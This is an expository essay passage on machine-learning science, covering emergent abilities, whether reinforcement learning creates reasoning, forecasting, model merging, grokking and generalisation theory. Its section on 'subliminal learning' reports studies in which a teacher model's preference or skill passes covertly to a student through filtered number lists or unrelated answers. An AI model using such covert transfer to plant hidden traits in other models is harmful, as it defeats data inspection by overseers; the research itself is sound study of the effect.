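In-context learning improved fairly steadily as models grew, but some other abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is at most a weak kind of emergence. In three-digit addition, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model got 80 per cent (figures quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025). Asking a model to write out its steps helped with reasoning problems only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more.

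One case closely resembles the predictions of a missing principle described earlier. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training goal might be the cause. They recommended a network that could read text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which read in one direction like GPT-3, later did better than guessing when Google enlarged it to 540 billion parameters. Something besides size also mattered, because a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded at 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as large, had scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

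Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created most of these jumps by the way they scored the answers. If a model has the same chance of getting each token of an answer right, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of a completely correct answer ≈ (chance of getting one token right)<sup>number of tokens</sup>

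For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Chance of a completely correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Giving credit only for perfect answers would make a model appear to jump from very poor to good, while counting correct tokens would show that the first model was already halfway to good performance. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably get none right out of a hundred. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of real answers, but it reproduces the general shape of the published results.

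They tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Under the second rule, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 in a two-way choice turns no credit into full credit. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

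Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact matching could hide gradual progress, and found that models too small to score above chance were still assigning higher probabilities to the right answers. They thought this explanation was incomplete because no one could use it to predict the size at which a model would begin to succeed. People also often care whether the whole answer is right, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the new scoring had fully explained away emergence.

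A stronger reply is that some abilities appear suddenly even under gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their *training loss*, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, and this also held under gradual scoring. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in small networks, though the smallest did not always fit it. Abilities with such a threshold appear in a more orderly way, but someone who has only seen models that have not reached the threshold cannot tell where it lies.

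Chance also plays a part. Training starts from random values, and in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that otherwise identical networks could end up either good or bad at a task, with few in between. As networks get larger, the proportion of good ones may rise gradually, say from one in ten to nine in ten. Developers who can afford to train only one large model of each size would see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the larger size had suddenly made the ability possible.

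Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside networks at the moment an ability appeared. They used Pythia, a family of public models with ten versions of each of five sizes and copies saved throughout training. In one task, a sequence of numbers began to repeat and the model had to predict the next number. The probability the model assigned to the correct number stayed close to zero, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, at a different time in each version. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten versions of each of the two largest sizes did.

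At the time of the leap, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token and others began to copy from the earlier match, as in Olsson's induction mechanism. The researchers took the relevance scores of up to 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the leap and put them into the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did, which is good evidence that these scores were what it had lacked.

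Harsh scoring does not easily explain this finding, because the researchers measured the probability of a single token. But the finding concerns jumps during training, whereas the original claim was about jumps between models of different sizes. The models were also small, with at most 410 million parameters, and each task consisted of a single prompt. Both sides can be right about different measurements. A model learns many skills at different times, so its average loss can fall smoothly even if it acquires some of them suddenly.

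### What should count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues think this dispute has little to do with emergence as scientists normally use the word. For them, something has emerged when a system's parts have organised themselves so that the system can be described much more briefly. To predict how water flows through a pipe, for example, an engineer needs the water's pressure and density but not the position of every molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. Sudden success isn't enough either, since nobody would call a program's success emergent just because it failed until the programmer wrote the last line.

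So Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, although nobody had given it a board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this case because other researchers have described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make it much less compact than a real model of the game.

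The induction head arguably meets their standard better, at least in small models. Someone who has read a few sentences about finding a match and copying what followed can predict what the network will do with any repeated sequence, without knowing its parameters. Researchers do not yet have descriptions this short for most of what large models do.

They also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is extremely capable at arithmetic but cannot apply it to other kinds of problem, whereas a mathematician uses a few adaptable ideas to explain more and more. They doubt that language models are intelligent in this sense. For example, monkeys and people can both learn arbitrary pairings of symbols by trial and error, but a person who has had the task explained can learn them within minutes. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language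 model. In-context learning looks rather similar, since a few words in a prompt can change which task a model does, and function vectors show that its internal activity changes accordingly. But the change disappears with the prompt, so it is not the lasting reorganisation that people undergo when they understand something.

### Does reinforcement learning create new ways of reasoning?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described models that had apparently learned to check their work without being taught to. To train one of them, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made the model more likely to write the correct solutions and less likely to write the others.

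The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches. In one solution it stopped to reconsider its method, which the company's researchers called an "aha moment". They had rewarded it for correct answers but not for checking its work, so the checking appeared to be an unplanned ability.

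Critics replied that the base models could do this already. According to *NeuReasoner* (2026), such models sometimes produce "aha moments" without any reinforcement learning. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. If a base model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. Training may therefore only make a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

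More recent experiments support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, though the base model solved each one within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can make it nearly as good as the trained version. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives "Alright" as one such opening. Careful working presumably follows openings like this in the training data. The researchers confirmed that such cues come from the data by replacing one with an arbitrary token, which then also triggered reasoning.

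*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a good argument for the other side, that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple steps. A long solution is correct only if every step is, so the formula for ten-token answers also applies to ten-step solutions. If training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.9, solutions that it almost never completed become common. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested a related idea by teaching a model simple ways of altering strings of letters, then rewarding it for combining two of them. The model also got better at longer combinations, which it had not been trained on.

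Longer training may also matter. In the experiments with the 29 problems, short training mostly taught the model to format its answers as required. When the researchers continued for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even under scoring that ignored formatting. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present at the end. This shows that the training changed the network, but the base model might still have been able to reach the same answers some other way.

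The two sides also mean different things when they say a model already has an ability. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in principle a base model can write any proof if it makes enough attempts. We can reasonably say that a model already has an ability if it succeeds once in 64 attempts, but not if it succeeds once in a billion. Giving a base model many attempts can also overstate its ability. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, for example, 1,000 random guesses have about a 63 per cent chance of including it.

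This kind of training is limited on its own, because a model whose attempts are all wrong gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the result depends on the difficulty of the problems. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems the base model already solves fairly often, and may teach it something new on problems it can only just solve. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though much of that evidence comes from small models, and companies have trained their best models for much longer.

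R1-Zero's checking is therefore less mysterious than it first looked. The base model had learned to imitate the many texts in which people check their work, and rewards for correct answers made it check more often, though nobody had planned for it to rely on checking so heavily.

### How well can developers forecast abilities?

Developers can forecast training loss much better than abilities. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on a test in which models judged whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which got almost everything right.

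Similar limits remain in 2026. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's loss on one collection of text to predict its loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times as much computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that scores on actual tasks follow less regular curves. One reason is that post-training can greatly change what a model does without changing the computation used to train the base model.

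Reasoning models caused this problem for one forecasting method. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compared what pairs of models had written on tests that had become too easy, and researchers used the comparisons to predict the abilities of models released half a year later. The method worked fairly well in general but underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 were at mathematics. It also needed output from the new models, so a developer could not have used it to predict a model's abilities before training it.

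Others have tried to predict when an ability will appear during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success at this in 466 training runs of small networks that first memorise their examples and only later learn the general rule. But forecasts tuned to one kind of training did not stay accurate for another, and one promising set of warning signs failed when the researchers tested it on new runs. Nobody has shown that these methods work on a large language model.

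Forecasters also need a test for the ability they want to predict. Wei and colleagues pointed out that researchers probably do not know everything a language model can do when given examples in its prompt, so a developer could correctly predict a model's score on every existing test and still miss an ability that none of them measures.

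## Do artificial systems do anything that no natural mind does?

Developers are especially likely to miss an ability that no person or animal has, because nobody would think to test for it. To count as a new function, it must contribute to the machine's performance, be absent from people and animals, and be more than a faster or larger version of something they do. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers instantly does not qualify, because people can multiply them slowly with a pencil. Sonar does not qualify either, because bats also find their way by echoes. For a time it would have seemed to qualify, since engineers were detecting submarines by their echoes about twenty years before Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats use echoes.

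### Copying and merging what networks learn

Artificial systems can transfer knowledge by copying parameters, which is the most obvious candidate for something no natural mind does. When developers train a large model, they usually run many copies of it on different examples, average the changes computed from those examples, and apply the average to every copy. The result is the same as if one network had been trained on all the examples, so each copy benefits from examples it never processed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, has argued since 2023 that this gives digital systems a major advantage over brains.

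Developers can also combine networks after training them separately. They start with copies of one model and train each copy on a different task. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a *task vector* as the trained copy's parameters minus the original ones. Adding several task vectors to the original model gives

new parameters = original parameters + *λ* × (sum of the task vectors)

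where *λ* is a number that controls the size of the change. The merged model can often do all the tasks, sometimes better than the specialised copies.

The two-connection network that illustrated forgetting can also illustrate merging. Its output is *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input), and both strengths start at 1. One copy learns to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0), which raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* unchanged, so its task vector is (2, 0). Another learns to give 4 for (0, 1), so its task vector is (0, 3). With *λ* set to 1, the merged network has the strengths

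(1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 4)

and gets both answers right, although neither copy practised both tasks.

If the second copy had instead learned to give 8 for (1, 1), training would have raised both strengths equally, to 4, for a task vector of (3, 3). The merged strengths would then be (6, 4), which give 6 instead of 3 on the first task and 10 instead of 8 on the second. Training on the two tasks together would have found strengths of 3 and 5, which are right for both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that added task vectors interfere, as they do here, unless the tasks change the parameters in nearly independent directions.

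Merging usually fails completely if the networks started from different random values. One network might use its first unit to detect cats and its second to detect dogs, while another does the reverse. Averaging them would produce two units that each respond to both animals. Brains couldn't be averaged either, because no two people have matching sets of connections.

Some organisms seem to transfer learning physically. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews experiments on a slime mould, a single-celled organism. Slime moulds normally hesitate to cross a bridge containing a bitter or salty substance, but get used to it after several days. When researchers let a trained slime mould fuse with an untrained one, the untrained part crossed just as readily. Reid objects that after fusion there is only one organism, whose contents have mixed. The memory may be salt that the trained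 cell had absorbed, and a later study found that repeated exposure made slime moulds avoid salt more. In 2018, researchers in California reported that RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks made untrained slugs more sensitive to touch. Both cases involve a general change in how strongly an organism responds, which is much less than a skill or a set of facts.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

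Copies of a model can also influence each other in a way nobody planned. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student never received the instruction about owls, but after training it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

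Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with a teacher that loved cats. They trained one student in a way that could change all its parameters freely, and another in a way that could change each table of parameters in only one direction. After training on 25,800 number lists, the restricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, and the freely trained student only 3 per cent. With 500,000 lists, the freely trained student also acquired the preference strongly, which counts against other researchers' earlier conclusion that the effect was an artefact of restricted training. Repeating 10,000 lists forty times was much less effective than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions and additional data both make a student less likely to memorise individual lists, and so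 favour simple changes such as a liking for cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having started out identical. The toy network shows why this matters. The copy that learned to give 3 for (1, 0) has strengths of 3 and 1, so it gives 4 for (1, 1). Suppose this copy is the teacher, and a fresh copy of the original network learns to give 4 for (1, 1). The student's strengths both rise from 1 to 2, so its output for (1, 0) also rises from 1 to 2, closer to the teacher's 3, though nobody trained it on that input. A student that started with strengths of 4 and −2 would also give 2 for (1, 1) before training, but the same training would move its output for (1, 0) from 4 to 5, further from the teacher's 3.

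According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), the original argument covers a single small step of training, whereas real students take many. Still, the argument fits the finding that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model made by another company. Feng and colleagues, however, detected weak transfer between different base models. In a related experiment, preferences passed between model families through answers to ordinary questions. Later investigators found faint traces of the preferences in those answers, and people could often spot these traces by reading the answers.

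Researchers disagree about what carries the preference when the text contains only numbers. Much of it seems to lie in a few tokens that teachers with different preferences would choose differently. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens accounted for about two-thirds of the measured effect of an owl preference on a sequence. However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that, in a set of 60,000 examples, most of the effect survived when the researchers excluded the first token in each example where teacher and student differed.

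Some versions of the experiment also use data that are less unrelated than they look. A student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to many possible tokens, instead of only from the tokens it writes. Those possible tokens include animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing animal names from the probabilities the student learned from reduced the transfer drastically, though not to zero.

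A liking for cats does not improve a model's performance, so by itself it does not count as a function. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a useful skill could pass between models in the same way. They trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6 per cent. When the researchers restricted both models' training to the attention layers, the student scored 59.8 per cent and the teacher 95.2.

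The original model could already count letters a little, so this training may have strengthened an existing skill. The same team therefore tested an arbitrary skill, predicting the outputs of a small network with random parameters. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. A student that learned only from the teacher's written text got the format right every time but predicted the answers no better than always guessing the average.

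People pick up accents and mannerisms from each other without noticing, but only by hearing or seeing them. Nobody is known to have become better at spelling by reading random numbers written by a good speller. Subliminal learning is therefore a fairly good candidate for a new function, although it is unreliable and developers would usually do better to copy the parameters. It was also a surprise. Anyone who knew how computers store numbers could have predicted that engineers would be able to copy a trained network, but researchers had to train models on each other's output to find out that preferences could pass through lists of numbers.

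### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

A machine might also think with concepts that people lack. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

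The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with several worse lines. They then looked for a simple pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred line, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

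Many of these patterns applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already had. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the patterns. To find the novel ones, they recorded AlphaZero's activity on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from games between strong human players. They kept a pattern only if they could reconstruct it better from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining patterns. This tests novelty only indirectly, because it measures how AlphaZero represents human games, not what the players were thinking.

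Four grandmasters then each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero chose for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to only 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone, or whether the second set was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

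The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened the enemy king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had not seen how the first could prepare for the second. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero combines familiar ideas more freely because it never learned human rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early.

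The grandmasters studied only four puzzles for each concept. If people can learn a concept from so few examples, they already have the functions needed to use it, namely judging positions and planning. AlphaZero had new knowledge rather than a new function. A concept that no person could learn would be a better candidate for a new function, but this method was unlikely to find one because it selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network. Such a concept would also be hard to recognise, because a grandmaster who failed to learn it might only need more examples, as Schut and colleagues suggest about one player who did worse after the lesson.

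### Can a sorting program be patient?

Zhang, Goldstein and the biologist Michael Levin (2024) claim in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* to have found unexpected abilities in much simpler systems. They studied sorting algorithms, which programmers have used for decades to put lists of numbers in order. Normally one program controls the whole list, but they made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule. Under the bubble rule, for instance, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They also "froze" some cells so that those cells could not move on their own.

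The cells sorted themselves, and when some cells were frozen, the list ended up with fewer errors than it did under a single controlling program. Sometimes the list became less ordered before it became more ordered. Zhang and colleagues called this "delayed gratification" and found that it increased under the bubble rule as more cells were frozen. They define a goal as a state that a system can reach despite obstacles, and intelligence as skill in reaching such goals. By these definitions, the list shows a minimal form of intelligence.

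However, the patience comes from how the researchers measured order. They counted how many cells were larger than the one to their left, with the first cell always counting as correct. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 scores three out of four. Under the bubble rule, the only possible swap is between 4 and 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers the score to two. Two more swaps complete the sorting. But one can also measure disorder by counting all the pairs that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. This count goes from three to two to one to zero, and every swap under the bubble rule reduces it by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. By this measure the list never becomes more disordered, so it shows no delayed gratification.

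Another of their findings does not depend on such an interpretation. When they gave cells in the same list different rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather during sorting, although this was not part of any rule. In a mixture of selection and insertion rules, the share of cells next to one of their own kind rose from 50 per cent to a peak of 69, compared with 57 when the two kinds differed only in name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells with the faster rule reach their places first and so end up near each other. This is a good example of weak emergence, but it is not a new function, because the gathering does not help sort the list. Coping with frozen cells does help, but it is not new either, because living tissue also copes with damage, which is why the researchers chose to model it.

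### Strange intelligence or digital storage?

Machines may combine abilities in ways that no person does, even if no single ability is new. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman skill at some things and surprising mistakes at others. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are countless goals and environments, they argue, any single scale of intelligence has to weight them arbitrarily.

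For example, suppose a person scores 8 at folding laundry and 4 at remembering case law, while a machine scores 1 and 10. If both skills count equally, the person leads 12 to 11. If memory counts double, the machine leads 21 to 16. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose between such weightings.

They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ score show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such scores in people. KataGo's failure to detect that its stones were surrounded fits this account well. But a failure can still teach us something narrower. The Wrights learned about adverse yaw from a glider that otherwise flew well, without needing to rank it against a bird.

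Strangeness in this sense describes the pattern of a machine's abilities, so it does not show that any of them is a new function. The pattern can change quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did between March and September 2026. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains.

Copying, merging and subliminal learning remain the best candidates for things that artificial systems do and no natural mind does. A sceptic could reply that these are properties of digital storage, not of intelligence. Anyone can copy a spreadsheet perfectly, but that doesn't make the spreadsheet intelligent. If surgeons could read and rewrite every connection in a brain, people could copy their memories too, without thinking any differently than they do now.

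This is a good objection to counting plain copying as a function of intelligence, but it is less convincing about merging. Adding together the changes made to two copies of a spreadsheet would rarely produce one that could do what both copies did. When merging networks works, it is because of how they represent what they have learned. Subliminal learning likewise depends on how networks learn.

A better objection is that people already pool what they learn by talking, writing and teaching. If the function is described that broadly, merging is a new mechanism for an old function, like the propeller. But teachers can pass on only what they can explain or demonstrate, and their students still have to practise. Merging can combine two skills in one network without further practice, even if no one can explain either skill. No person or animal is known to do that, so under this narrower description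 it is a new function, though a modest one.

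## How far has theory explained what already works?

Engineers merged networks before anyone could explain when merging would work, and much of machine learning has developed in the same order. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, complained about this while accepting an award at the field's main conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). *An Addendum to Alchemy*, by his fellow prizewinner Recht (2017), explains that they meant the word to describe a way of getting practical results, not as an insult. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi's point that alchemists gave us metallurgy and glass-making but also believed that leeches cured diseases.

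Yann LeCun, whose neural networks had read cheques in the 1990s, found the talk insulting. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory of them, as with the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He also warned that insisting on theory can be harmful. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, and had turned to methods that came with proofs.

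The steam engine is a good example of a technology that worked before theory explained it. James Watt's engines had been running for decades when Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. The aeroplane is a weaker example because Kutta published a paper on lift in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The computer is weaker still because Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Even a list of perfect examples would show only that theory can follow a working technology, which does not guarantee that it will do so for artificial intelligence.

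In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could understand what experienced builders already knew. He said he was not asking for more mathematics. He and his colleagues later suggested removing parts of a program one at a time to see whether it still worked. The Wrights had done something similar when they used a bicycle wheel to test one coefficient on its own.

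### Why don't large networks just memorise?

A network *generalises* if it does well on examples outside its training data. According to older theory, a model with far more parameters than examples risked memorising the examples and failing on everything else. Large networks had enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they generalised.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the networks could memorise. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and gave each one a random label, so a frog might be labelled a lorry. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned every label. On new photographs it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again got every training photograph right, but it also got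 85.8 per cent of the new ones.

This was a problem for the standard explanations, one of which used *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a given kind of model can match labels chosen by tossing coins. If the best such model matches 60 per cent of the coin tosses and misses 40 per cent, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A low score guarantees that a model will do about as well on new examples as in training. Since networks can match practically any labels, they score about 1, which guarantees nothing. The measure also ignores the true labels, so it gives the same result for the network that learned to recognise frogs and the one that learned nonsense.

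Engineers also use techniques called *regularisation* to discourage memorising. *Weight decay*, for example, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the photographs raised the network's accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. The gain is useful, but the network had most of its ability to generalise without these techniques.

The training procedure may favour some solutions over others. If the strengths *a* and *b* in the earlier network, whose output is *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input), both start at 0 and someone trains it to give 2 for the inputs (1, 1), training raises them equally and stops at 1 and 1. Strengths of 100 and −98 would also fit this example perfectly, but training reaches the smallest pair that works, although nobody specified that the strengths should be small. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that training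 does this in simple models of this type, but said that this tendency did not explain why some deep networks generalise better than others.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the success of enormous networks as a puzzle. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues instead that long-standing theory can account for flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions. If so, the explanation was available early, but hardly anyone had used it to predict that enormous networks would work.

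### Error that falls twice

Textbooks used to recommend a model of moderate size. A model that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large also fits the noise, so error on new examples should fall and then rise as the model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called *double descent*, in which the error peaks at roughly the size where the model can just fit all its training data, then falls again as the model grows further.

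More parameters can help a model that already fits all its training data, and a small example shows how. A model with one connection has a single training example, with an input of 0.1. The correct output is 0, but someone has recorded it as 0.5. To fit this mistake, the connection needs a strength of 5, so the model outputs 5 for an input of 1, where the correct output is also 0.

Now add a second connection, whose input is 1 in the training example and 0.1 in the new one. If training starts from zero, the strengths settle at about 0.05 and 0.5. They still fit the mistake exactly, but the output for the new example is only about 0.1. At the peak a model has just one way to fit its data, however wild, while a larger model has many ways and training can settle on a mild one. (With less convenient numbers the second connection would help less.)

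Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that Belkin's group found it in random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. The finding was not entirely new, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to related work from 1989 onwards. So this is partly a case of earlier work being neglected, as with the Smeaton coefficient.

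### A network that learned to add by turning

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on puzzles similar to arithmetic. Some networks memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on the others, then long afterwards began to get those right too. This delayed success, which the researchers called *grokking*, surprised even people used to large networks.

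In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 70 + 60 makes 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the rest right.

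The network had turned addition into rotation. With the numbers spaced evenly round a circle, each is about 3.19 degrees further on than the last, and the method works like this:

1. Convert each number into an angle, represented by its sine and cosine. Here 70 becomes 223.0 degrees and 60 becomes 191.2.
2. Add the angles, using rules such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. The total is 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2.
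3. For each possible answer, take the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The angle for 17 is also 54.2 degrees, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible.

On this circle the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore used five circles, on which the step from each number to the next was 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as long as on this one. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 about −2.

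To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its errors much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions slightly worse.

Nanda and colleagues could then follow the method's development by testing how well earlier versions of the network did with those five frequencies alone. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between then and pass 9,400 it gradually built the rotation method, while its results on new sums hardly changed. Those results suddenly improved only when weight decay then removed what the network had memorised. But the researchers could not predict when the improvement would come, and it did not come at all without weight decay or some other regularisation.

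Grokking is quite general. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that dealt with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that did arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits straight lines to data, so it is hard to see grokking as a secret of intelligence.

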